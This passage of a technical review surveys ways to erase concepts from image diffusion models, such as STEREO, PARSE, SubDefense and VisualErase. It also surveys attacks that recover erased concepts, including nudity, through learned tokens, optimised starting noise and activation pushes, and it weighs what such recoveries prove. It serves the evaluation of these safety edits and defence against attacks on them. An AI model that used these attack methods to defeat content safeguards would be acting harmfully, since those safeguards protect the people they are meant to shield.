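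Zhang and colleagues also attacked their own models with Concept Inversion. It succeeded in 36% of cases for churches, compared with 6% for UnlearnDiffAtk. The rates were 44% and 8% for garbage trucks, and 28% and 2% for Van Gogh's style. They attribute the difference to the larger search space of free vectors. The length of the search may matter too, since AdvUnlearn trains against vectors updated only 30 times, while Pham and colleagues' tokens had 1,000 updates. Longer searches would slow AdvUnlearn's training, which already takes about 22 hours on one GPU for 1,000 steps at 78.57 seconds each.

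*R.A.C.E* (2024) saves time by using a single step of textual inversion for each attack. *Receler* (2023) instead trains small modules, called erasers, that are added to the model, and alternates between erasing the concept and learning adversarial prompts.

### STEREO: collecting tokens and erasing once

In *STEREO*, Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) use adversarial training only to collect tokens. They first tried erasing "church" along with a list of synonyms, but Concept Inversion still brought churches back, so STEREO builds its list by running the attack.

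In the first stage, the method erases the concept with an objective similar to ESD's. It then runs textual inversion on the erased model, using example pictures from the original model, and adds the learned token to the list of things to erase. The method repeats these steps. Each new token has to work on a model trained against the earlier ones, so it has to produce the concept in a different way.

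By the end of this stage, the model resists attacks well but draws other things badly. STEREO discards it, keeps the list of tokens, and goes back to the original weights for a single final erasure. The training target for this erasure combines several directions of guidance:

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)+\sum_j\eta_j\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_j,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right].$$

The weight $\eta_j$ is negative for the concept's name and the learned tokens, and positive for anchor concepts that the model should keep. Srivatsan and colleagues also tried using the list with two simpler objectives. ESD's objective, which only pushes the model away from the tokens, reduced image quality. The objective from Ablating Concepts, which only pulls the model towards a substitute, let more attacks succeed.

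The tokens on the list come from models that STEREO has thrown away, so replaying them on the final model would not be an adaptive test. Srivatsan and colleagues ran Concept Inversion as an attack on their models, and other groups have since done the same. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, tested STEREO beside their own defence, PARSE. They report these success rates, with image errors from the garbage truck models:

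| Model | Garbage truck, by name (%) | Garbage truck, UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | Garbage truck, Concept Inversion (%) | Van Gogh, Concept Inversion (%) | Image error (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 96.20 | 92.01 | 97.14 | 65.50 | 14.23 |
| ESD | 3.20 | 40.02 | 93.81 | 27.20 | 14.43 |
| UCE | 0.00 | 16.83 | 92.10 | 76.60 | 14.58 |
| RECE | 0.00 | 27.13 | 92.74 | 55.30 | 14.88 |
| RACE | 0.00 | 15.90 | 92.70 | 95.50 | 17.74 |
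| AdvUnlearn | 0.00 | 2.03 | 91.32 | 54.88 | 14.98 |
| STEREO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.76 | 16.89 | 16.42 |
| PARSE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.58 | 6.02 | 14.42 |

Tests with typed prompts are a poor guide to how well a model resists learned tokens. AdvUnlearn almost completely blocked UnlearnDiffAtk on garbage trucks, but Concept Inversion succeeded about as often against AdvUnlearn as against ESD. The 91.32% success rate is more than double the 44% that Zhang and colleagues measured for the same object. The two groups probably trained their tokens differently, and a developer who ran only the weaker search would have overestimated the defence.

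STEREO's resistance is better supported because several groups have reported it. *SuMa* (2025) reports that Concept Inversion still defeats RACE, while STEREO resists it but loses image quality. SuMa's own method maps the model's representation of garbage trucks onto that of semi-trailer trucks, a closely related concept. Attacks succeed against it about as often as against STEREO, and it does less damage to image quality. Chen and colleagues had slightly more success against STEREO, using SubAttack tokens that recovered nudity in 21.67% of cases.

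### SubDefense: blocking directions in the embedding table

Chen and colleagues turned SubAttack into a defence called SubDefense, which a developer can add to a model that is already erased. They run the attack, collect $K$ orthogonal tokens as the columns of a matrix $V$, and remove those directions from every row of the embedding table:

$$v_i\leftarrow Pv_i,\qquad P=I-V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

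A projection like $P$ removes its chosen directions completely, so a longer vector cannot bring them back. The attacker needs another way to recover the concept, such as the "kirk" vector.

Typed prompts use the rows of the table, so they lose the blocked directions. SubAttack's tokens lose them too, because they are weighted sums of those rows. A Concept Inversion token is a free vector, so it can still contain the blocked directions. Chen and colleagues therefore also replace each learned vector $v$ with $Pv$ before the text encoder receives it.

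They learned new SubAttack and Concept Inversion tokens after applying the defence and did not replay old ones. These are the results for an ESD model with nudity erased and 100 directions blocked:

| Attack | Before SubDefense (%) | After SubDefense (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.11 | 0.00 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 51.11 | 4.56 |
| SubAttack | 97.56 | 42.33 |
| Concept Inversion | 85.11 | 75.67 |

Blocking more directions reduced Concept Inversion's success rate further, to 37.44% with 270, 18.11% with 350 and 8.89% with 390. Blocking 390 removes more than half of the 768 dimensions available to any token. The CLIP score for ordinary captions fell from 30.13 to 29.58 with 100 directions blocked and to 24.72 with 350. Chen and colleagues did not measure image quality at 390, but it was presumably even worse.

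Even the low rates may flatter the defence. Chen and colleagues describe projecting whatever vector Concept Inversion has learned. If the search itself ignored the projection, it may have relied on directions that the defence then took away. A better-informed attacker would minimise $\mathcal{L}(Pv)$, with the gradient

$$\nabla_v\mathcal{L}(Pv)=P\,\nabla_u\mathcal{L}(u)\Big|_{u=Pv}.$$

This search would use only the directions that the projection does not remove. Pham and colleagues made the same kind of adjustment for negative prompts.

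SubDefense did better on objects when the attack was SubAttack. Blocking 100 directions reduced the recovery of churches from 91.33% to 40.22% on ESD and from 82.67% to 3.22% on UCE. These results are less informative about other attacks, because the defence is made from SubAttack's own tokens. SubDefense can also strengthen a model that already has a good defence. On STEREO, blocking 20 directions reduced SubAttack's success on nudity from 21.67% to 6.67%.

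The side effects on related concepts are uneven. Blocking 20 directions for Van Gogh on an ESD model lowered the CLIP score by 0.80 for Van Gogh prompts, 0.49 for Monet and 0.44 for Picasso. Scores for general painting prompts hardly changed. Blocking 50 directions lowered the Van Gogh score by 1.19, while the Rembrandt score rose slightly.

Projecting free vectors also requires control over the software. A company that hosts the model can project each uploaded embedding before use, but someone who has downloaded the weights can skip that step. They can also restore the original embedding table, because the erased models in these experiments share Stable Diffusion 1.4's public text encoder. SubDefense, like a negative prompt, therefore can't be enforced once the weights are public.

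### PARSE: projecting the values

PARSE moves the projection from the embedding table to the cross-attention layers, where it acts on the values. Real words and learned tokens both pass through these layers, so a free vector cannot avoid the projection. A developer can also store it in the weights, because

$$P\,(W_V\,c)=(P\,W_V)\,c.$$

A user would then have to change the model's weights to remove it, whereas SubDefense treats free vectors in an extra step that a user can skip.

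To choose which directions to remove, PARSE first measures how each word in the vocabulary steers the denoiser by taking the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. It ranks the words by how similar their effect is to the target's, then uses CLIP to check whether images generated from the top-ranked words show the target. Words whose images consistently show it form the erase set, and the rest of the vocabulary forms the retain set. If the target is an apple, for example, "fruit" may steer the denoiser in a similar way, but it stays in the retain set if its images don't consistently contain apples.

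Let the columns of $E$ and $R$ be perpendicular unit vectors that represent the values of the two sets. PARSE removes from $E$ whatever it shares with $R$, and then projects out what is left:

$$E\leftarrow\operatorname{orth}\big((I-RR^\top)E\big),\qquad P=I-EE^\top,$$

where "orth" makes the columns perpendicular unit vectors again. The retain set has about 40,000 words, far more than the number of dimensions. If $R$ covered everything their values span, there would probably be nothing left to erase, so in practice it must represent only part of that span.

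PARSE then attacks the edited model with textual inversion. It passes the learned token through the value matrices to get a vector $v$, and computes how much of it is new:

$$r=(I-RR^\top)(I-EE^\top)\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

If $r$ is longer than 0.6, PARSE adds its direction to $E$ and repeats the search, up to five times. This rule protects ordinary images, but a token that brings back the concept through directions shared with retained words will have a short $r$, so PARSE will not block it.

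The table shows attack success rates of only 8.58% for garbage trucks and 6.02% for Van Gogh's style, with almost no increase in image error. Most of the protection against garbage truck tokens came from choosing the words and protecting the retain set. With those two parts alone, Concept Inversion succeeded in 13% of cases, and adding the repeated attacks reduced this to 8.58%. With the repeated attacks alone, it succeeded in 62%.

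Each edit takes 10.7 minutes on a data-centre GPU, after a one-off 4.9-hour calculation for the vocabulary. So far the evidence comes from PARSE's own developers, and Concept Inversion resembles the attack that PARSE trains against. Saha and colleagues also point out that a linear projection may not capture concepts that depend on combinations of words.

### VisualErase: changing what the denoiser does with a picture

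*VisualErase* trains the denoiser on pairs of pictures, without searching for tokens. Each pair has a picture that shows the concept and an edited copy without it. For Van Gogh's style, the edited copies are realistic versions of the same scenes. The method adds noise to the original picture and trains the denoiser to recover the edited copy.

If $z^{\text{src}}$ is the latent of the original picture and $z^{\text{ref}}$ that of its edited copy, the noisy latent is $z_t=\alpha_t z^{\text{src}}+\sigma_t\epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the amounts of picture and noise. The denoiser would recover the edited copy if it predicted

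$$\epsilon^{\text{redir}}=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}=\epsilon+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\left(z^{\text{src}}-z^{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The second form shows that the denoiser learns to treat the brushwork as part of the noise and remove both together. VisualErase trains it to do this with the picture's prompt and with an empty prompt. Another term keeps the denoiser's predictions for the edited copies close to the original model's.

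A pseudo-token works by getting the denoiser to predict the true noise in pictures of the concept. VisualErase trains the denoiser not to make that prediction, but only with two kinds of prompt, so its resistance to a new pseudo-token depends on the training generalising to vectors the denoiser has never received. Concept Inversion is a fairer test of VisualErase than of STEREO or PARSE, because VisualErase did not use the attack during training.

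For Van Gogh's style, Concept Inversion succeeded in 0% of cases on VisualErase, 4% on STEREO and 44% on AdvUnlearn. Each rate appears to come from 50 images, so VisualErase and STEREO differ by only two images, and VisualErase's true rate could be as high as about 6%. The attack also seems to have been weak here. It succeeded in only 8% of cases on ESD, compared with 27.20% in the PARSE experiments and 75.22% in Chen and colleagues' more lenient test, which counted an image if Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three guesses. For nudity, Concept Inversion succeeded in only 3.5% of cases even on the unedited model, so the 0% on VisualErase is little evidence of a good defence.

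VisualErase has a clearer advantage against TINA+, which searches for starting noise and uses an empty prompt. TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style in 46% of cases on STEREO and 68% on AdvUnlearn, but in none on VisualErase. It recovered a singer's erased likeness in 94% of cases on STEREO and 6% on VisualErase. Blocking learned tokens evidently does not prevent recovery through the starting noise.

Most of the protection came from training with the empty prompt. Training only with the pictures' own prompts left TINA+ at 66%. Training with both kinds of prompt reduced this to 0% but raised the image error to 22.0. Adding the term that keeps the edited copies unchanged lowered the error to 14.7, close to the unedited model's 14.0 and below STEREO's 15.8. Training took 14.2 minutes, compared with 30 for STEREO. The experiments covered a style, a likeness and nudity, so it is still unclear whether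 the method works as well for objects such as churches.

### Restricting a token before publishing it

Wu and colleagues put the defence inside the token. Their method protects people who publish pseudo-tokens and want to prevent certain uses of them. For example, someone might share a token for the Eiffel Tower but not want others to use it for fake pictures of the tower on fire. The publisher chooses a list of censored words and learns a vector that works normally except when one of those words is in the prompt:

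$$v_*=\arg\min_v\Big[\ell\big(y(v),x\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(y(v)\oplus w_i,\,x_i\big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the textual inversion loss, $x$ stands for pictures of the tower, and $y(v)$ is a neutral prompt containing the token. The second part adds a censored word $w_i$, such as "on fire", to the prompt and trains the same vector to produce an unrelated picture $x_i$. This is a backdoor, which attackers normally use to make a model misbehave when a trigger word appears. A single vector can hold few such exceptions, and a long list of censored words can interfere with the token's normal use.

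The method suits published weights because the restriction is part of the vector and works even on unedited Stable Diffusion. But it applies only to the published token, so anyone with a few photographs of the Eiffel Tower can learn a new token without the restriction.

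## Whether recovery proves that the concept was still in the model

Papers that recover an erased concept usually conclude that it was in the weights all along. The argument has four steps:

1. The erased model's weights stay fixed during the search.
2. The search learns only a small vector.
3. With that vector in the prompt, the model draws the erased concept.
4. The concept must therefore have been in the weights.

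Xie and colleagues base PROBE, their test for video models, on this argument. They write that any recovery "must originate from information already encoded in the frozen parameters". Pham and colleagues do not assume this. They point out that if textual inversion could create concepts that a model had never learned, even filtering the training data might not keep unwanted content out.

### What the example pictures supply

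Gal and colleagues invented textual inversion for things that are missing from the training data, such as a user's own teapot. The model can draw that teapot because its weights contain general information about teapots and the user's photographs supply the rest through the learned vector. When the model draws it, the four-step argument wrongly implies that this particular teapot was already in the weights.

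The same could happen with an erased concept. Suppose an edit really removed tench from a model but left other fish intact. A vector that encodes an olive-green fish with small scales and rounded fins might still produce pictures that a classifier labels as tench. The vector would then be describing a tench through features the model still has, whereas the four-step argument assumes that it retrieves a stored concept.

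A pseudo-token can hold enough information either to select a concept that is still in the model or to describe one that has been removed. Selecting one concept out of a million takes 20 bits, and a pseudo-token of 768 four-byte numbers holds 24,576 bits. The latents of 30 photographs contain almost 500,000 numbers, so a pseudo-token can't store the photographs, but it could hold a detailed description.

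Recovery does prove a weaker claim, that the frozen weights can draw the concept when they receive a suitable input. A developer who only wants to know whether users can get churches out of a model may need nothing more. Whether the edit removed anything is a different question, and the answer depends on how often the same search would succeed on a model that never had the concept. If $K$ is the claim that the erased model kept the concept and $R$ is a successful recovery, Bayes' rule gives

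$$\frac{P(K\mid R)}{P(\neg K\mid R)}=\frac{P(K)}{P(\neg K)}\cdot\frac{P(R\mid K)}{P(R\mid\neg K)}.$$

The four-step argument assumes that $P(R\mid\neg K)$, the probability of recovering the concept when the model no longer has it, is zero. If the search would succeed half the time on a model without the concept, a recovery can at most double the odds that the model kept it. Measuring that probability requires a control experiment.

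### Film characters and a missing digit

Pham and colleagues ran two such experiments. The first used unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four film characters. To see how well the training data covered each character, they searched LAION-5B, a public collection of web images, for the pictures whose CLIP encodings were closest to the character's. They found many pictures of Sonic the Hedgehog and Miles Morales, a recent Spider-Man, but only a few of Gwen Stacy and none of Spider-Man 2099, who appears in a film released after the dataset. Textual inversion worked much better for the two common characters than for the two rare ones.

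In the second experiment, they trained two diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One model trained on all ten digits and the other on every digit except 0. Textual inversion worked worse on the model trained without 0s.

Both results support the four-step argument, but the evidence is limited. It covers four characters and one digit, and Pham and colleagues show sample images without reporting success rates. "Worse" could also include partial success, so the experiments don't show how large $P(R\mid\neg K)$ is. The comparison between the film characters also has problems. Spider-Man 2099 has appeared in comics since 1992, so the training data may include drawings of him that a search for film-like pictures missed, and his costume may be harder to draw than Sonic.

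The digit experiment is cleaner, but it may understate what textual inversion can do in a large model. A model trained on nine digits has very little to build a tenth from, while Stable Diffusion can draw thousands of things, and a learned vector could combine many of them.

A stronger control would be a model of similar size, trained on the same data with all the churches taken out. Researchers could run the same search on it, using the same 30 photographs and classifier. For an artist's style, the control could be a model trained on photographs alone. Training such models is expensive, which may be why these papers rely on smaller tests. Rusanovsky and colleagues found that starting noise for erased concepts is about as probable as starting noise for ordinary pictures. This is little help in judging whether the concept was still in the model, because suitable starting noise might be just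 as easy to find for a concept the model had never learned.

Even without a better control, some recovery rates are high enough to suggest that the pseudo-token does more than describe the concept. On Pham and colleagues' UCE model, the name "French horn" produced the instrument in 0.4% of images, while the pseudo-token produced it in 99.4%, about the same as the name's 99.3% on the unedited model. A pseudo-token that only combined features of other brass instruments would probably have failed more often. The pseudo-token for tench reached only 20.6% on the UCE model, which is harder to interpret because a good description of a fish might do as well.

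Negative prompts and SAFREE leave the weights unchanged, so the concept was certainly still in the model. Its presence is only in question for T2VUnlearning, the one method tested that edits weights. PROBE's gain in object accuracy against T2VUnlearning is small, and a rough description of the concept could account for it, particularly since the search starts from the concept's name and learns from the unerased model's clips. Xie and colleagues' comparison also doesn't include a model that never learned the concept.

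They also found that the learned tokens improved the videos' visual quality, which they take as a sign that the tokens keep the model within its normal range. The better quality makes it less likely that the detectors were responding to visual artefacts. But a token that described the object well would also produce clean videos.

### When the search finds nothing

A failed search is weak evidence of removal. A single working vector is enough to prove that a model can still draw a church, but proving that it can't would require ruling out every possible input. If a pseudo-token produces no churches in 500 images, its true success rate is probably below about 0.6%, but that limit applies only to that vector. Xie and colleagues accept that a failed recovery does not prove complete removal, although they later attribute one failure to recover a politician's likeness to near-complete removal.

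It is also unclear what score complete removal should produce. Pham and colleagues describe the aim of machine unlearning as a model that behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. A model that had never trained on churches might still draw a few when given a well-chosen vector, so the right target is that model's rate, which may be above zero. An erased model that scores lower may be suppressing churches, not just lacking knowledge of them. Lu and colleagues raise a related problem, that it isn't obvious whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also affect Edvard Munch's.

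Lu and colleagues' distinction between avoidance and destruction is easiest to see in Bayes' rule. The probability of a picture $x$ given a prompt $c$ is

$$p(x\mid c)\propto p(x)\,p(c\mid x).$$

Avoidance interferes with guidance, which corresponds to the second factor, so the prompt no longer steers the model towards churches, although the model could still draw them. Destruction lowers $p(x)$ itself, making pictures of churches less probable whatever the prompt. In their final abstract, Lu and colleagues say only that destruction may remove the concept entirely.

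To tell the two apart, they ran several tests on the same erased models. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier found the concept, averaged over ten objects and three styles. In the completion test, the unerased model runs the first five or ten of 50 denoising steps and the erased model runs the rest.

| Erased model | Unrelated concepts (%) | Textual inversion (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | Extra noise (%) | Completion after 5 steps (%) | Completion after 10 steps (%) |
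|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 75.0 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 |
| RECE | 71.7 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 |
| ESD-x | 71.3 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 |
| ESD-u | 70.4 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 |
| Task vector | 60.4 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| STEREO | 52.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 52.2 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more often and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

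The three models that best resisted textual inversion were also the worst at drawing unrelated concepts. General damage to the models, which Pham and colleagues had suggested as the reason for such resistance, seems to explain only a small part of these results. STEREO's textual inversion rate for churches was 6.3%. Given UCE's rate of 71.2%, one would expect about 50% if STEREO had lost its ability to draw churches only as much as its ability to draw other things.

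This estimate assumes that damage affects typed names and learned tokens equally, but a damaged model might be especially hard to search. Researchers could check by running the same search on the same model for something the developer had not erased, such as a bicycle. If that search also failed, the failure to recover churches would be little evidence of erasure.

No single test detected every case in which a concept remained. Textual inversion was the strongest test overall, but on the gradient ascent model it recovered the concept in only 0.6% of images, compared with 6.5% for UnlearnDiffAtk. STEREO, which is trained against learned tokens, resisted almost every test, but the concept returned in 21.2% of images when the model started from an image that had already been through ten denoising steps.

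### How much each test gives away

The completion test also supplies information about the concept. After ten of the 50 steps, noise still makes up about 96% of the latent's variance in Stable Diffusion, but a model that can draw churches has already begun to lay one out. The gradient ascent model received the same kind of unfinished pictures and was about as damaged as STEREO, but it completed the concept in only 3.2% of images. Not every damaged model can therefore produce the concept from an unfinished picture. STEREO probably kept some ability to draw it that gradient ascent removed or disrupted.

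Lu and colleagues' inpainting test gives the model far more information about the concept. Part of a picture of the concept is covered, and the erased model fills the gap. The classifier then found the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the images, depending on the erasure method. But it was applied to the whole image, including the part that the model had not painted, so a steeple outside the covered area could be enough for a detection. CLIP scores for the covered area alone are more informative. They fell from 29.5 for the unedited model to 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO. The task vector model had resisted textual inversion, but it still filled the gap recognisably when part of *The Starry Night* was covered.

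In the extra-noise test, the only outside information comes from CLIP choosing the best of seven images, which conveys less than three bits. The concept still returned in more than a fifth of images from UCE and both ESD models. Even DDPM, a standard sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, brought the concept back in 13.0% of images from ESD-u, 20.4% from ESD-x and 16.9% from UCE. Random noise contains no information about churches, so these results are much better evidence that the weights kept the concept than recovery by textual inversion is.

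Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that extra noise gives an erased concept a positive probability of returning. The proof adds little to the evidence from the measured rates, because Gaussian noise can in principle reach any latent, so it would also apply to a model that had never learned the concept.

In another test, Lu and colleagues examined what the model generates in place of the concept as the edit gets stronger. They generated 25 images per concept at each strength and tracked the images' average CLIP encoding. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images moved steadily away from the original concept and settled on one consistent alternative. With ESD, they became more varied, like images generated without a prompt. Lu and colleagues interpret the first pattern as destruction of the concept and the second as avoidance, but concede that avoidance can also produce consistent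 replacements. Ablating Concepts, for example, trains the model to generate a chosen substitute, which would appear consistently even if the original concept remained intact.

Lu and colleagues conclude on their project page that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The results for UCE and ESD support this well, because the concept returned even with noise alone. The case for destruction is weaker because it rests mainly on failed searches, and STEREO's completion results show that a different kind of input can change the outcome.

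### Starting noise and an untrained network

TINA gives the erased model no text at all. Xiang and colleagues take a picture of the erased concept, generated by the original model, and work backwards to starting noise from which the erased model should reproduce it. One step of the deterministic sampler DDIM, rearranged to run backwards, is

$$z_t=\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}\,z_{t-1}+\left(\sigma_t-\frac{\alpha_t\,\sigma_{t-1}}{\alpha_{t-1}}\right)\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t),$$

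where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are again the amounts of picture and noise. The unknown $z_t$ is on both sides. The usual shortcut is to use the noise prediction for $z_{t-1}$ instead, but without a prompt the errors build up and the picture loses the concept. TINA therefore adjusts $z_t$ by gradient descent until both sides agree, with 25 updates at each of the 50 steps.

On models with tench erased, TINA succeeded in 70% of cases for ESD, 72% for STEREO and 78% for Scissorhands, which edits the weights most closely connected with the concept. Concept Inversion succeeded in 40%, 2% and 0%, respectively. Xiang and colleagues wrote that TINA's success "proves that current methods merely obscure concepts".

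Their own follow-up undermined that conclusion. Xiang and colleagues ran the same search on a denoiser with random weights, which had never trained on any picture, and it still reproduced the targets:

| Search on an untrained denoiser | Van Gogh's style (%) | A singer's likeness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DDIM inversion | 48 | 86 |
| TINA | 60 | 88 |
| TINA with a noisy starting point | 28 | 60 |
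| TINA+ | 0 | 0 |

A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose the untrained denoiser always predicts zero noise. The second term in the formula disappears, and multiplying the remaining factors over all the steps leaves

$$z_T=\alpha_T\,z_0.$$

The "noise" at the end is the original picture at about 7% of its strength. Running the sampler forwards scales it back up and recovers the picture perfectly, though the denoiser has contributed nothing. A real untrained network doesn't predict exactly zero, but Xiang and colleagues measured the latent shrinking in a similar way.

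This makes TINA's success rates hard to interpret. TINA recovered Van Gogh's style from 44% of the pictures on a STEREO model, compared with 60% on the untrained network. That result gives no reason to think STEREO had left the style in the weights.

TINA+ adds two safeguards. It skips the first tenth of the backward path by mixing ordinary random noise into the picture, and it penalises latents that are too small. For a latent with $D=16{,}384$ numbers, normal diffusion from the picture $z_0$ would give an average squared length of

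$$m_t=\alpha_t^2\lVert z_0\rVert^2+\sigma_t^2D.$$

The penalty starts when the squared length falls more than ten standard deviations below this value. The faint copy in the simple case would be about 90 standard deviations too small by the last step. With the penalty, the untrained network failed every time, but erased models still reproduced most of the pictures. For churches, the success rate averaged 89.5% over eight erasure methods, with 90% for Scissorhands and 78% for STEREO.

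TINA+ is therefore a much better test, but an untrained network is a weak control. Xiang and colleagues designed the penalty around that network's particular failure, so the 0% rate partly reflects that design. A trained denoiser has learned edges, textures, buildings and skies, and people routinely use DDIM inversion to edit photographs of things that were not in the training data. A model trained without churches might therefore pass the size check and still reproduce a picture of one. The rates for churches also vary little between erasure methods, from 78% to 94%. Either all eight methods left behind nearly the same visual information, or the test depends more on general drawing ability than on information about churches.

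The penalty depends only on the latent's overall size, so a latent of the right size could still contain traces of the picture. At the last step, the penalty is zero even when the squared length is about 11% below normal. Each search also produces starting noise for one particular target, whereas a pseudo-token works with hundreds of different random starts, so it can't succeed by copying the layout of a single photograph.

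As further evidence, Xiang and colleagues fed the optimised noise for four objects into models erased with ESD and plotted the resulting activations. Although the noise showed little grouping by object, the activations formed four clear clusters, which Xiang and colleagues interpret as leftover representations of the erased concepts. But they fed each object's noise into a different model, the one with that object erased, so the clusters could partly reflect differences between the models.

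The method also works on PixArt, an image model with a different architecture that uses a transformer as its denoiser. After Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, typed prompts produced no parachutes in 50 attempts, while TINA+ produced them in 42.

### Directions from the original model

In their audit, Shi and colleagues shift the erased model's activations by a fixed vector derived from the original model's activations. To build this vector, they train sparse autoencoders on the original model alone. These are small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They select 30 features whose response to the concept weakened after the erasure, and apply the shift at three places in the denoiser.

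The audit's plan covered 13 concepts and six erasure methods, and 67 of the 78 combinations had enough cases in which the original model drew the concept and the erased model didn't. The audit counted a concept as recovered if the push beat a random one by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. The concept was recovered in 40 of the 67 combinations, including 26 of the 28 involving objects or nudity but only 14 of the 39 involving styles or copyrighted characters and logos. The total of 40 combines results from two rules for choosing where to push, which on their own recovered the concept in 22 and 37 combinations.

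The audit has better controls than most of the other tests. The more successful rule had an average success rate of 40%, compared with 2% for random features and 4% for features belonging to a different concept. The concept's return therefore depends on a specific push, not just on disturbing the model. But the push may supply what is missing. Shi and colleagues found that it can make the concept appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. They give three possible explanations for a recovery: the edit weakened a signal that the push strengthens again, the push bypasses a blocked route, or the model builds the concept from the information the push supplies. They leave open how much information the erased model kept.

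A model trained without cats would help to separate these explanations. If its later layers couldn't turn a "cat" direction into an image of a cat, success on an erased model would be good evidence that the erased model's later layers had kept something specific to cats. The control with a different concept's features can't settle this because it changes only the features and tests the same model.

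Some recoveries also looked less convincing than the detector's results suggested. Some images had cat fur but no cat. For bicycles, the push often filled the scene with repeated frames that displaced the person in the prompt. In a fresh test on cats erased with UCE, with all settings fixed in advance, the push produced a cat in seven of 48 images (15%), compared with 76% in the original experiment. A random push produced none. In a separate sample, human raters found a recognisable cat in the right scene in ten of 20 images with the push and one of 20 with a random one. The effect seems real, but the first estimate was probably too high. On Flux, a similar test with English springers gave 11 successes out of 48, barely more than the eight for a random push.

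The poor results for styles reflect the choice of features more than the erasure. When Shi and colleagues tested the same erased models using the full average difference between matched prompts instead of 30 selected features, the success rate for styles rose from 24% to 37%, and the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner came back. For objects, the same change lowered the success rate from 68% to 20%.
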